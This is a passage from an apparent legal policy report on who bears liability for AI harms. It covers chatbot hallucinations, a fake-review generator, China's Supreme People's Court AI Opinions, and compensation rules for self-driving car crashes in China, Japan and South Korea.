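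The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It had completed the government's filing and security assessment, and gave evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court held that these measures were enough for a service that people mainly used for writing and looking things up.

Under this test, liability depends mostly on how the company built and presented its service, and little on what happened in the conversation. When Liang challenged the false answer, the chatbot repeated it. A general warning that answers may be wrong does not help a user decide which ones are wrong, especially when the chatbot repeats a false answer. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, welcomed the ruling as guidance but told Sixth Tone, in *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, that courts should also consider how much the content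 could affect users' rights.

Liang would probably have lost even if the company had been careless. The court found no actual loss, since the false answer had not affected Liang's later decisions. The case is therefore a weak guide to liability when a hallucination causes serious harm. An applicant who missed a deadline because a chatbot invented the date could show an actual loss, though the provider would point to its warnings. CTILS treats it as an open question what care a provider owes to children, elderly people and others at particular risk, especially where the result is mental harm or death.

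### A tool for writing fake reviews

Providers have less protection when they design a service for a wrongful purpose. In May 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court released a ruling on a tool that wrote product recommendations and travel guides for a social media platform. Users entered a product's name and brand, clicked once, and received several hundred words that read like an account of personal experience, according to eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*. The platform, which required its users to share real experiences, sued the two companies behind the tool.

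The companies used names associated with the platform, copied its style and encouraged users to publish the tool's output there. The court held that the platform had a legally protected interest in the authentic content it had built up. It found that the companies had not taken reasonable care in how they ran the tool or in its purpose, and ordered them to pay 100,000 yuan in damages and expenses.

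Those facts distinguish the case from Liang's. A general chatbot will also write a fake review if asked, but its provider can say it did not know what the user wanted, whereas these companies had chosen the purpose themselves. METI reasons similarly about a Japanese developer that sells an image generator as a way to make pictures of celebrities.

The claim was for unfair competition, so the money went to the platform, not to the shoppers whom the reviews misled. A shopper would have to bring a separate claim and show a loss. The SPC Opinions later supported claims for punitive damages by consumers whom a seller defrauds with an AI-generated celebrity endorsement.

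### The Supreme People's Court's 24 articles

By 2026, lower courts had reached conflicting decisions in these cases. The Supreme People's Court set up a drafting group in 2025 and issued the SPC Opinions on 7 September 2026. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* (2026) explains that the Court chose a policy document because a formal judicial interpretation is meant to last and is usually slow to draft, which suits settled law better than AI. The drafters consulted lower courts, government departments, companies and selected scholars, but not the general public. The Court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body for legal questions, then reviewed the text.

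The Court expects to add guidance through its case database and its answers to judges' questions. The drafters could not agree on whether AI-generated content can be copyrighted or whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission, and left both questions open.

#### Fault as the default

Under article 3, a court applies ordinary fault liability unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumed fault. In Legal Daily, the law professor Sun Haoliang sees this as a check on judges who apply strict liability too readily. Physical AI products remain subject to product liability, and the Opinions have separate provisions on vehicles.

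Article 3 also lists what a judge should consider when deciding whether someone was at fault:

- the setting in which people use the AI, and how autonomous it is;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it are;
- the possible risks and how far they could spread;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far a user who did wrong with the AI could foresee and control the damage.

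These factors give judges a common vocabulary, but the same factor can support either side. Greater autonomy could help a provider because it makes a particular output harder to foresee, but it could also count against the provider because a company that releases a less controllable system arguably needs stronger precautions. Article 3 does not settle which argument should win. Under the general principles in article 2, courts should also distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones and open models from closed ones, since their makers have different degrees of control.

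A judge could apply the factors to a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. The risk is serious, the provider can predict that users will ask about doses, and it could direct such questions to a verified database. If it did not, the patient would have a reasonable claim. The same provider would have a much better defence if its chatbot gave the wrong birth year for a poet and a student lost marks.

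#### Liability after notice

Article 7 covers output that harms someone's personality rights, such as reputation and privacy. The provider is liable for the damage if the victim notifies it and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the output. The notice must include initial evidence of the infringement and the victim's real identity. If a user deliberately tricks a model into producing the content, the user is liable, and the provider can be liable too if it ignores a notice.

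Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Court's research office, defended this rule in *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？* (CCTV News, 2026). He argued that a provider cannot predict and check every answer in advance, because a model produces an enormous volume of output that depends on its training data, its parameters and what the user types, but that it can act once someone has reported a specific problem. People's Court Daily reports that the drafters considered generative AI similar enough to online platforms for the safe-harbour rule to apply by analogy.

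A provider is responsible to the regulator as a producer of content, but it gets protection designed for platforms when a defamed person sues. The difference is defensible, because an order to fix a model and an award of damages serve different purposes. It is still a little odd, because the provider's own system composed the false statement, rather than storing a user's words as a platform does.

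The analogy also works less well in practice because an AI provider has no single post to delete, as a platform does. The model may repeat a false claim in other words when someone phrases the question differently, so a filter that blocks one sentence may not be enough. Victims may also take a long time to find out what a chatbot's answers to strangers include about them.

Suppose a chatbot starts telling users in January that a restaurant owner has a conviction for fraud. The owner finds out in June and sends a notice, and the provider blocks the statement within two days. The owner cannot recover under article 7 for the customers lost between January and June. The owner could still argue under article 3 that the provider was careless from the start, but the heading of article 7 instructs judges to be cautious about holding generative AI providers liable, and many judges may treat notice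 as the normal condition for liability.

The Opinions have no article on red flags, but People's Court Daily reports that the judicial committee did not rule out applying article 1197 to providers that ignore an evident risk of infringement. The committee believed that companies should not take the profits without the responsibility. This could help the restaurant owner if, for instance, the provider's own tests had shown that the model regularly invented convictions, though the owner would have to obtain those tests.

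Under article 8, victims can also apply for an injunction before the case ends if they have evidence of harm that would be hard to repair. They can seek one against users, online services and AI providers. Liu reports that Si Yanli, the research office's deputy head, gave the example of someone whose face a user has put into a fabricated sexual video. A quick order may help that person more than damages a year later.

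#### What a notice cannot repair

Xu Wei (2026), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that damages for generated content should be modest even when the provider is liable. Xu reasons that a provider is usually only negligent and that its chatbot usually shows the false content to few people. Courts can rarely calculate the loss exactly, so they would mostly have to set the amount at their discretion. Xu would normally award nothing for emotional distress and would exclude "downstream" losses that follow from the generated content.

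Xu distinguishes harm to privacy from harm to reputation. If a chatbot reveals a private fact, the harm exists whether or not many people saw it, because anyone could have asked. Damage to reputation depends on whether users believe the answer, which depends partly on how clearly the provider warned them. As chatbots become more accurate, people will trust them more, so a false statement may do more damage.

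One weakness of the argument from limited reach is that a single reader, such as an employer or a bank, can be enough to ruin someone. If a court treated a lost job as a downstream loss, the victim would not be compensated for the worst part of the harm.

Xu's proposals for correcting false statements are more promising. A provider that keeps conversation records knows who received a false answer and could send those users a correction. A newspaper cannot target its corrections nearly as precisely, because it does not know who read a particular article. Providers could also publish corrections on a dedicated page.

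#### Copyright and open-source software

For copyright, the Opinions mostly follow the approach of the Hangzhou Ultraman case. A company cannot escape liability just because an AI made the picture, but its liability should match its control and its duty of care. Judges consider the type of service, where the training data came from, each party's part in creating the content, the precautions and the profits. The Guangzhou court's simpler reasoning, which found infringement from the similar picture alone, now looks less likely to succeed in a claim for damages.

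A court may find developers not liable if they supplied code modules free of charge under an open-source arrangement and published the modules' functions and safety risks, according to *以人为本智能向善* (People's Court Daily, 2026). Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on law and AI at Tsinghua University, explained in *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (CCTV News, 2026) that such developers earn nothing from the software and cannot control what others do with it. The condition about publishing risks gives developers a reason to disclose weaknesses that later users could guard against.

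#### Who must produce the evidence

The fault rule leaves victims with the problem Liang faced, since they must prove that a company was careless when they cannot see inside it. The Opinions ease this burden most for copyright owners, who have to show only that the AI generated the content and that it is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce the facts about its model that Li Jian described, and may have to support them with scientific theory.

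Other victims can rely on a more general evidence rule. If a party holds documents or electronic data and refuses to produce them without good reason, the court may accept the other side's claim that this evidence is unfavourable to the party withholding it. In *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), Beijing News commentator Cheng Zijiao considers this one of the most valuable rules in the Opinions and notes that its effect will depend on how firmly courts use it. Japanese courts have a similar power.

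Under article 17, judges must also guide the parties to produce relevant evidence in time, and use experts and technical investigators where needed. This could greatly help someone who sues over an invented conviction without a specialist lawyer. They may not know that a provider keeps test results, complaint logs and earlier versions of its filters. A judge who knows this can suggest asking for them.

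The victim still bears the burden of proof, and loses if the company produces all its records and they do not show what went wrong. A provider that kept few records could also truthfully say that it has nothing to hand over. Zhao advises companies to keep good technical records because the records may later affect whether a company is found liable, but careful companies are the most likely to follow this advice.

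### Room for error

The Court's main reason for the fault rule is that the AI industry is young. Zhao reports that the Court wanted to avoid excessive liability that could discourage innovation. The Opinions call for an environment that encourages exploration and tolerates failure. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that Zhang Jun, the Court's president, had already told the national legislature in March 2026 that courts had "accurately grasped the 'margin for error' in technological innovation". According to Shen, the most contested issue in drafting was whether rules would hold the technology back.

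The strongest part of this case concerns scale. A chatbot may answer millions of questions a day on every subject, and a provider that paid for each wrong answer would owe money for errors that no existing method could have prevented. It might refuse to answer questions on law or medicine, and people who cannot afford a lawyer or a doctor would lose useful answers. A small company would also find it harder than a large one to bear the financial risk.

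The claim that the industry is too young to pay is less convincing. People's Court Daily puts the size of China's core AI industry in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, over $160 billion. An industry of that size can buy insurance and spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Under the fault rule, the person hurt by an unavoidable error bears that cost. Strict liability could also be limited to certain injuries, such as physical harm from wrong medical advice, so that providers would not have to pay for minor errors such as a wrong date.

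The judicial committee's members did not accept that innovation should always come first. They wanted judges to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for the safety of what they sell. The Opinions include both the aim of promoting innovation and the aim of making companies more responsible for safety, so a judge could cite either in a hard case.

Chinese scholars have not agreed on an alternative. Xu describes four camps, which favour fault liability, presumed fault, strict liability, or different rules for different uses. Under presumed fault, the provider would have to explain its own precautions, and a careful provider could still win. But providers would have to defend against many weak claims, including ones like Liang's. A court could reduce that burden by requiring proof of real harm before the provider has to explain anything.

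The fourth camp's approach is closest to that of the Opinions, which already separate physical products from generated information and call for judges to consider the setting. But dividing by form puts a medical chatbot and a poetry generator under the same basic rule, with only the level of care differing. Dividing by risk would treat the medical chatbot more like a medical device.

A change of that kind would need legislation, and scholars have offered drafts. A project at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, produced one that DigiChina published in translation as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). In 2024 a group that included the law professors Zhang and Yang proposed another, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. It sets out situations in which developers, providers or users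 would be liable for the misuse of AI. It would also allow companies to train models on copyrighted material in most cases and protect content that people create with AI's help. These provisions would resolve the two copyright questions that the Supreme People's Court left open.

Neither draft is a government bill or has legal force, so judges cannot apply them, though a party's lawyer could cite them as evidence of expert opinion. Until the legislature acts, a court can treat a dangerous AI service more strictly only by raising the standard of care, as the Hangzhou court suggested for healthcare and companionship.

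## Who answers for a self-driving car's crash in China?

After a car crash in China, the compulsory insurer pays first, and the side responsible for the car pays the rest, mostly according to fault. Legislators wrote these rules for human drivers, but they also apply to self-driving cars. Shenzhen and Shanghai have added local rules on who pays when a car may have no driver. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations by self-driving cars but would barely change the compensation rules. Victims may gain more from the SPC Opinions, which help courts obtain crash data, and from a mandatory safety standard that takes effect in July 2027.

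### Insurance first, then fault

Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law sets the order of payment. The compulsory insurer compensates the victim up to a limit. If the loss exceeds that limit and the crash was between two motor vehicles, the party at fault pays the rest. If both were at fault, they share it in proportion to their fault.

Pedestrians and cyclists get more protection. If they were blameless, the "motor vehicle party" pays the rest of their loss, and it pays less if there is evidence that they were partly at fault. If the motor vehicle party was not at fault, it pays at most 10%, and it pays nothing if the pedestrian or cyclist hit the car on purpose.

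Suppose a car injures a pedestrian, who has medical bills of 100,000 yuan and is legally owed another 400,000 yuan for a disability. Under limits that regulators set in 2020, the compulsory insurer pays up to 18,000 yuan for medical costs and 180,000 yuan for death or disability if the driver bore any responsibility. If the driver was entirely to blame, the insurer would pay 198,000 yuan, and the driver or the driver's commercial insurer would pay the other 302,000. If the pedestrian had climbed over a motorway barrier and the driver could not have stopped, the compulsory insurer's limits would fall to a tenth of those amounts, so it would pay 19,800 yuan. The driver would pay at most 10% of the remaining 480,200, and the pedestrian would get less than 68,000 yuan.

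Much therefore depends on whether the motor vehicle party was at fault, which is hard to judge when nobody was driving. A court could ask whether the car broke a traffic rule, or whether a careful human driver would have avoided the crash. It could also ask whether a company made a mistake in designing or running the car, but then the pedestrian would need evidence from inside the company.

The statute is also unclear about crashes in which nobody was at fault, which could become a larger share of the total as automation removes human mistakes. If a sensor fails unforeseeably and the car hits someone on a crossing, one clause makes the motor vehicle party pay because the pedestrian was blameless. Another clause seems to cap the payment at 10% because the motor vehicle party was blameless too. It makes more sense to apply the cap only to pedestrians who caused their own accidents. Otherwise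 a blameless pedestrian would recover in full only from someone at fault, much as under ordinary fault liability.

Article 76 does not define the motor vehicle party either. Under article 1209 of the Civil Code, a person who borrows or rents a car pays for a crash, and the owner pays only for their own fault, such as lending the car to someone without a licence. A robotaxi passenger uses the car but has no control over its driving. The operator is the obvious party to pay, as You Yunting thought after Hello's crash in Zhuzhou, but the national statute does not state this explicitly.

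### Local rules in Shenzhen and Shanghai

Two cities have filled this gap with binding local rules. Shenzhen's are in articles 53 and 54 of its Regulations on the Administration of Intelligent Connected Vehicles. Shanghai's cover driverless vehicles and apply only in the Pudong New Area, a district in the east of the city.

| | Shenzhen (since August 2022) | Pudong, Shanghai (since February 2023) |
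|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Level 3 and above | Driverless vehicles that companies test or operate |
| Who pays the victim if the car's side is responsible | The driver, if there is one; if a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager | The company that the vehicle belongs to |
| Recourse | Against the manufacturer or seller, if the car was defective | Against whichever system developer, carmaker or equipment supplier was responsible |

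Suppose a private Level 3 car in Shenzhen misreads a lane closure and hits a motorcyclist while the system is driving and the owner is in the driver's seat. The owner pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This helps the motorcyclist, who can claim against an identifiable person with an insurer, but it is harder on the owner, who has to prove that the system was defective to get the money back.

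In Pudong, the company that pays the victim probably has the car's logs and a contract with its suppliers, so it is much better placed to seek recourse. It also does not always have to show a defect, because the Pudong rule refers to responsibility more generally.

Victims claim first against the driver in Shenzhen and against the operator in Pudong, partly because the two sets of rules cover different cars. Pudong's rules do not cover private cars with drivers. When a robotaxi has no driver, victims in Shenzhen also claim against the owner or manager, usually a company.

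In November 2023, four ministries announced a national pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that is closer to Pudong's approach. The carmaker and the organisation using the cars had to apply together, and a safety operator had to sit in the driver's seat. That organisation also had to meet requirements on bearing liability for accidents, according to Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. Beijing's own regulation, in force since April 2025, covers cars from Level 3 to Level 5 (Standing Committee of the Beijing Municipal People's Congress, 2024).

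### What the draft traffic law would change

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, first considered the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. The public could comment until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). Chinese bills normally go through three readings before a vote. There are no reports of a second reading, so the draft had probably not moved past its first reading by early December 2026. Its last article leaves the effective date blank.

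The draft has a new chapter on self-driving cars. *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation, distinguishes automated driving from driver assistance much as SAE does, and limits automated driving to the conditions the system was designed for. Under article 95, the ordinary rules still apply to a car that has only driver assistance or whose automated driving is switched off.

Most cars would therefore see little change. Level 2 functions had 70.5% market penetration among passenger cars in 2026, while the first Level 3 cars ran only in designated areas, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

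#### Violations and compensation

Under the change in Article 97, if a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule while its automated function is on, the manufacturer or importer must answer to the authorities for the violation. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the automated function has to prove it, as Beijing News's *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026) explains. The manufacturer might show, for example, that someone had tampered with the car.

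Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, supports this change. In China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026), Zheng argued that rules built around drivers and their mistakes need adjusting, because it makes little sense to pursue a driver when the system was driving. That argument applies equally to compensation, but article 97 covers only violations.

Articles 91 and 93 would still govern compensation. Article 91 keeps the present law's order of payment and 10% cap. It also keeps the term "motor vehicle party" without specifying who that is when a system is driving. Article 93 makes manufacturers and sellers liable "in accordance with the law", a reference to ordinary product liability, if defective vehicles or parts cause a crash or make its damage worse.

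If a robotaxi ran a red light and hit a cyclist, the manufacturer would have to answer to the police for the red light. The compulsory insurer would pay the cyclist, and the motor vehicle party, probably the operator, would pay the rest of the damages. The cyclist could also sue the manufacturer, but would have to prove a defect. The manufacturer's burden of proof under article 97 would not apply in that lawsuit.

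A violation could still be useful evidence. If the police concluded that the robotaxi had run the light, the operator would find it hard to argue that the motor vehicle party was blameless and owed only 10%. The finding would also support a claim of defect, since a system that drives through red lights by itself is not as safe as it should be. Traffic rules would help a claimant much less in a crash where the car obeyed them all but reacted badly to something unusual.

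The draft also sets no fine for manufacturers. Its ordinary fines for drivers, owners and managers are 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 yuan in serious cases, and article 103 leaves the handling of self-driving cars' violations to later rules. A single 200-yuan fine would have little effect on a carmaker, but several thousand of them for the same software error might.

The timing of a handover could cause disputes too. Article 97 applies while the automated function is on. If a Level 3 system switched itself off one second before the car crossed a red light, the manufacturer could argue that the human had been driving. The police could answer that the system had created the danger and left no time to react. The draft sets no minimum handover period that would resolve the dispute.

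#### Testing, data and insurance

The rest of the chapter deals mainly with preventing crashes and investigating them.

| Article | What it would require or allow |
|---|---|
| 96 | A self-driving car must pass a test of whether it follows traffic rules. Its manufacturer must ensure that automated driving cannot be switched on outside its design conditions, and nobody may alter the function without authorisation. |
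| 98 | After a crash, the police may retrieve the car's data and commission technical tests. The manufacturer or importer must cooperate. |
| 99 | Self-driving cars need compulsory insurance, with details for the State Council, China's central government, to set. |
| 100 | Manufacturers must protect vehicle data and give the police what they need for investigations. |
| 101 | The authorities assess the risks of automated functions, and can order companies to suspend a dangerous system, stop its use or recall it. |
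| 102 | Manufacturers must train owners and managers, explain the design conditions truthfully, and not advertise anything that conflicts with them. |
| 103 | Ministries write the detailed rules on testing, violations and "functional unmanned vehicles". |

Article 99 is brief but could matter to victims, because the State Council could use it to raise the insurance limits for self-driving cars or to make manufacturers buy the policy instead of owners. Either step could change who bears the cost of crashes without amending article 91. The draft itself only encourages manufacturers, importers, owners and managers to buy additional commercial insurance.

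Article 98 gives the data to the police but not to the injured person. The police set out their findings on the causes of the crash and each party's responsibility in a document that victims can rely on in court. A victim who disagrees with those findings may still need the underlying data. The police already have some technical guidance, because the China Road Traffic Safety Association published a voluntary guideline on investigating crashes of intelligent connected vehicles in September 2025.

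### When a defect and a driver's mistake combine

Courts can already apply the Supreme People's Court (SPC) Opinions, which place crashes involving self-driving and driver-assistance cars under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. The Opinions direct courts to uphold product liability claims where a defect caused the crash. CCTV News's *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026) reports that they also allow a combined claim against a careless driver and the manufacturer or seller of a defective driver-assistance car.

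The victim may have to collect from both of them to get the whole sum. The Opinions rely mainly on article 1172 of the Civil Code, which applies when several parties separately cause the same damage. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or they pay equal amounts if the court cannot determine the shares.

Suppose a software defect stops a driver-assistance system from recognising a stationary lorry while the driver is watching a video. The car hits a road worker, whose losses exceed the insurance payment by 600,000 yuan. If the court finds the driver 70% responsible, the driver owes 420,000 yuan and the manufacturer 180,000. If the court cannot determine the shares, each owes 300,000. If the driver had no money and no commercial insurance, the worker could collect only the manufacturer's share.

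Under full joint liability, the manufacturer would owe the worker all 600,000 yuan and could then seek the driver's share from the driver. The Opinions leave some room for this because they refer to article 1172 "and other provisions". Article 1171 makes each wrongdoer liable for all the damage if its conduct alone was enough to cause it. The worker's lawyer could argue that the defect alone would have caused the crash. But the manufacturer would answer that an attentive driver would have braked, as Level 2 assumes.

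That premise also makes last-second handovers a difficult case. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史* (2026) describes crashes in which driver assistance switched off about a second before impact and told the driver to take over. In a fatal Xiaomi crash in March 2025, the driver also took over only seconds before impact. The article's headline calls this way of shifting blame history, now that manufacturers can share liability.

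That seems too optimistic. The victim still has to prove a defect, and a system that switches off when it reaches its limits may be working as designed. The victim would do better to argue that the warning came too late for any driver to use, or that the system should have kept braking after it gave up steering. The manufacturer would reply that the driver should have been watching throughout. Caixin's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court takes that view in criminal law, where a driver who leaves the driver's seat with the assistance on is still responsible.

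Under the Opinions, a manufacturer cannot avoid product liability simply by pointing out that the human was legally the driver. A separate mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and should give courts a firmer basis than opinion for judging a design.

### Misleading claims about automation

Some companies have sold driver assistance as "self-driving", which encourages people to stop watching the road. Under the Opinions, a manufacturer or seller is liable to consumers harmed by false or misleading claims about a car's level of automation, intelligence, performance or purpose. National Business Daily mentions terms such as "high-level intelligent driving" and "quasi-L3". Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told the newspaper that nothing below Level 3 should be called automated driving. Pony.ai has a commercial interest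 in that distinction, but the same distinction appears in SAE's levels and the draft law.

If a seller commits fraud, article 55 of the Consumer Rights Protection Law entitles the buyer to an extra award of three times the price, or 600,000 yuan for a car that cost 200,000, even if the buyer has not crashed. But not every misleading phrase is fraud, and a seller that described the car's limits accurately in the contract would have a reasonable defence. The buyer might then get only ordinary damages.

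A pedestrian hit by the car did not buy it and so cannot use this consumer remedy. The advertisement could still help the pedestrian in a product liability claim, as evidence that the manufacturer gave drivers inadequate warnings. If it showed drivers with their hands off the wheel, a judge could also reasonably increase the manufacturer's share of responsibility and reduce the driver's. The driver would remain liable for not watching the road, because a licensed driver can be expected to read a warning that appears every time the system starts.

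Article 102 of the draft law would address the same problem before any crash happens, by regulating what companies tell people. It would cover self-driving cars, whereas the Opinions also cover cars with only driver assistance, which have been the subject of the worst misunderstandings.

### The safety standard for Levels 3 and 4

In August 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It replaces a voluntary 2024 standard, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and does not cover self-parking. Ian (2026), in *Lidar mandate in China's first L3/L4 self-driving standard for 2027 debunked*, writes that companies will not be able to make, sell or import cars that fail to comply. Ian adds that the June 2026 draft did not require lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, despite online claims that it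 did. Manufacturers would still choose the sensors and be responsible for the result.

An automated system must be at least as safe as a "qualified human driver", according to Caixin's *China Mandates Strict Safety Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2026). The phrase is best understood as a competent driver who is paying attention. The average driver would be an easier benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A system could cause fewer crashes than the average driver and still make mistakes that no attentive person would make.

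Manufacturers will also have to show how they manage safety, from a car's design to its use on the road. China Daily's *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists risk management, simulations, tests on closed courses and trials on real roads. Together, these can form a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a motorway system might identify stopped lorries as a hazard, explain how the sensors detect them, and give the test results.

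A Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. Users must be told the system's level, limits and responsibilities in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays. A February 2026 draft of the standard required a Level 3 car to protect people if the driver did not respond, for example after a stroke. The car had to be able to change lanes and park without obstructing traffic, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026). If the final standard keeps these requirements, a Level 3 manufacturer will struggle to blame a crash entirely on a driver who failed to take over.

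The February draft also provided for a "black box". China already has a separate mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026. The recorders should help establish whether the system was on, when it prompted the driver to take over and what happened next. The official explanation of an earlier draft of that standard, *GB《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶数据记录系统》（征求意见稿）编制说明*, names a police research centre and the national centre for defective products among the project's leaders, and both need to reconstruct crashes. The leaders also included Baidu and the carmaker Geely, whose own cars could be under investigation.

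### How records and compliance affect proof

In a product liability claim, the safety standard could make it easier to prove a car was defective. Article 46 of the Product Quality Law defines a defect as an unreasonable danger to people or property or, where a national or industry safety standard exists, as a failure to meet that standard. If a Level 3 car sold in 2028 did not monitor its driver as GB 44721 requires, the victim would have a strong case that the car was defective. The victim would still have to show that monitoring would have prevented the crash.

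Manufacturers will argue from the same article that a car that met the standard had no defect, and the wording gives them some support. Victims can answer that the Civil Code makes manufacturers liable for defects without limiting defects to breaches of a standard, and that no standard can cover every danger. The victims' answer seems better for automated driving. Officials test a model in a limited number of situations and customers then drive it in millions of others, so it would be odd if passing the tests excused a failure the tests didn't cover.

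The human-driver benchmark further complicates the dispute. A victim could argue that the car did not meet the standard because a qualified driver would have avoided the crash. The manufacturer could reply that the standard applies to the system's overall safety, and that a car can be safer than a human overall while failing in a few situations where a human would not. Japan's METI faced a similar choice and treated both comparisons as relevant but not decisive, which would be a sensible position for Chinese courts too.

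Records may help victims more than the benchmark does. Like a risk plan under South Korea's AI Basic Act, a safety case can show which dangers the company knew about. If the safety case left out stopped lorries, the victim could ask why a careful company had not considered such an ordinary hazard. A good safety case can also protect a manufacturer by showing that engineers considered the hazard, tested reasonable alternatives and chose the safest one.

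Victims first need access to these records. Under the SPC Opinions, a court may, but does not have to, order manufacturers, sellers and operators that control the data to provide true and complete records of automated or assisted driving events, as far as the case needs them. This rule is more specific than the general rule on withheld evidence, and it applies to Level 2 cars as well as robotaxis. The Opinions focus on event records and other data needed to establish the facts, so a manufacturer could argue that its safety case, or its tests of other cars, goes further than necessary.

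Ji Xuehong, who directs a research centre on car industry innovation at North China University of Technology, would go further than the Opinions. Ji told National Business Daily that the side with more information should carry more of the burden of proof. A manufacturer could use its data to show that the driver ignored a takeover request or used the system outside its limits. If it could show neither, it would bear more of the risk. Neither the Opinions nor the draft law adopts this rule for compensation. The closest provision, Article 97 of the draft, covers only violations.

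Without such a rule, complete records may still fail to explain a crash. They might show that the system was on and detected a cyclist, but not why its model predicted that the cyclist would stop. The cyclist might be unable to prove a defect, and would have to rely on the insurer and the motor vehicle party for compensation. If the motor vehicle party was an operator with good commercial insurance, the cyclist could still recover in full. The operator would then face the same difficulty recovering that money from the manufacturer, unless their contract had already divided the cost.

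## Who answers for a self-driving car's crash in Japan and South Korea?

In Japan and South Korea, the keeper of a self-driving car compensates the people it injures, usually through insurers, even when a defect in the driving system caused the crash. The insurers can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Both countries wrote this scheme for human drivers and have kept it for automated driving. Victims rarely have to argue about anyone's fault, whereas in China they may have to, but manufacturers pay for their defects only if the insurers' recovery claims succeed. In 2020, South Korea passed a statute to support these claims. Japan has relied more on the transport ministry's reading of existing law, and its planned official crash investigations had apparently not begun by March 2026.

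### Who the keeper is

Under article 3 of Japan's *Act on Securing Compensation for Automobile Accidents* (1955, Japanese Law Translation), a person who puts a car into operation for their own benefit must pay compensation if it kills or injures someone else. A transport ministry panel's report, *自動運転における損害賠償責任に関する研究会報告書* (2018), identifies this person, the keeper, by the usual test of control and benefit. Under that test, the keeper is normally the owner of a private car or the company that runs a taxi.

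To escape liability, the keeper must prove all of the following:

1. The keeper and the driver took proper care in operating the car.
2. The victim or some third party was at fault.
3. The car had no structural defect or malfunction.

The requirement that the keeper prove someone else's fault matters most when nobody was careless. If a sensor fails unforeseeably and the car hits a blameless pedestrian, the keeper normally pays in full. In China, the same pedestrian might face an argument that the payment should be capped at 10%. Disputes over a late handover at Level 3 matter less to the victim, because the keeper is liable whether the human or the system was driving.

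Article 3 of South Korea's Guarantee of Automobile Accident Compensation Act is very similar. Shin Bong-geun (2018), in *자율주행자동차 사고의 민사책임*, describes it as close to no-fault liability. Shin explains that whoever can control the danger of running a car should answer for it, and whoever benefits from running it should bear the losses. The Korean Act protects passengers even more strongly. A keeper escapes liability to a passenger only if the passenger's injury resulted from their own intentional act or a suicide attempt, so a robotaxi company could not avoid liability to its passenger by blaming another driver.

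When a taxi has no driver, several companies might seem to be its keeper. A second Japanese panel concluded in *ロボットタクシー導入等に向けた自動運転における自賠法上の損害賠償責任に関する検討会報告書* (2025) that the keeper is the taxi company, even if it hires a technology firm to run the service, because it has the right to use the cars and directs their operation. The panel also concluded that a passenger is not the keeper, even if the car has a button for asking the system to stop, and neither is a company that only arranges rides through an app.

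The panel compared the technology firm with an employed taxi driver, who drives for someone else and so is not a keeper. Treating the taxi company as the keeper instead helps victims, who can see its name on the car. But the comparison favours the technology firm, which may be much larger than the taxi company and know far more about the driving system. The taxi company can still seek recourse against the firm. Under the transport ministry's outline in *自動運転ワーキンググループ 中間とりまとめ* (2025), their contract must also make the firm jointly liable if both companies owe the victim damages for a wrongful act.

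The panel did not consider privately owned Level 4 cars, because nobody was yet using them in Japan.

### What compulsory insurance pays

Japan's main limits for compulsory insurance date from 2002 and South Korea's from 2016.

| Loss | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Death, per person | Up to 30 million yen | Up to 150 million won |
| Permanent disability, per person | Up to 40 million yen | Up to 150 million won |
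| Other injury, per person | Up to 1.2 million yen | Up to 30 million won |
| Damage to property, per accident | Not covered | Up to 20 million won |

The keeper owes any damages above the compulsory insurance limit, and most keepers buy voluntary insurance to cover them. Even moderate injuries can exceed the limit. If a robotaxi in Japan breaks a cyclist's leg and the treatment and lost wages come to 4 million yen, compulsory insurance pays only 1.2 million.

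Japan's scheme does not cover keepers or drivers for their own injuries. If the owner of a Level 3 car is injured when the system steers into a wall, the car's compulsory insurance pays them nothing, and they have to claim on a personal injury policy or sue the manufacturer or seller. The 2018 panel thought this acceptable because the Act protects outsiders and because about nine in ten drivers with voluntary insurance had personal injury cover. An owner without that cover is in a poor position, since they have to prove a defect in a system they were entitled to trust.

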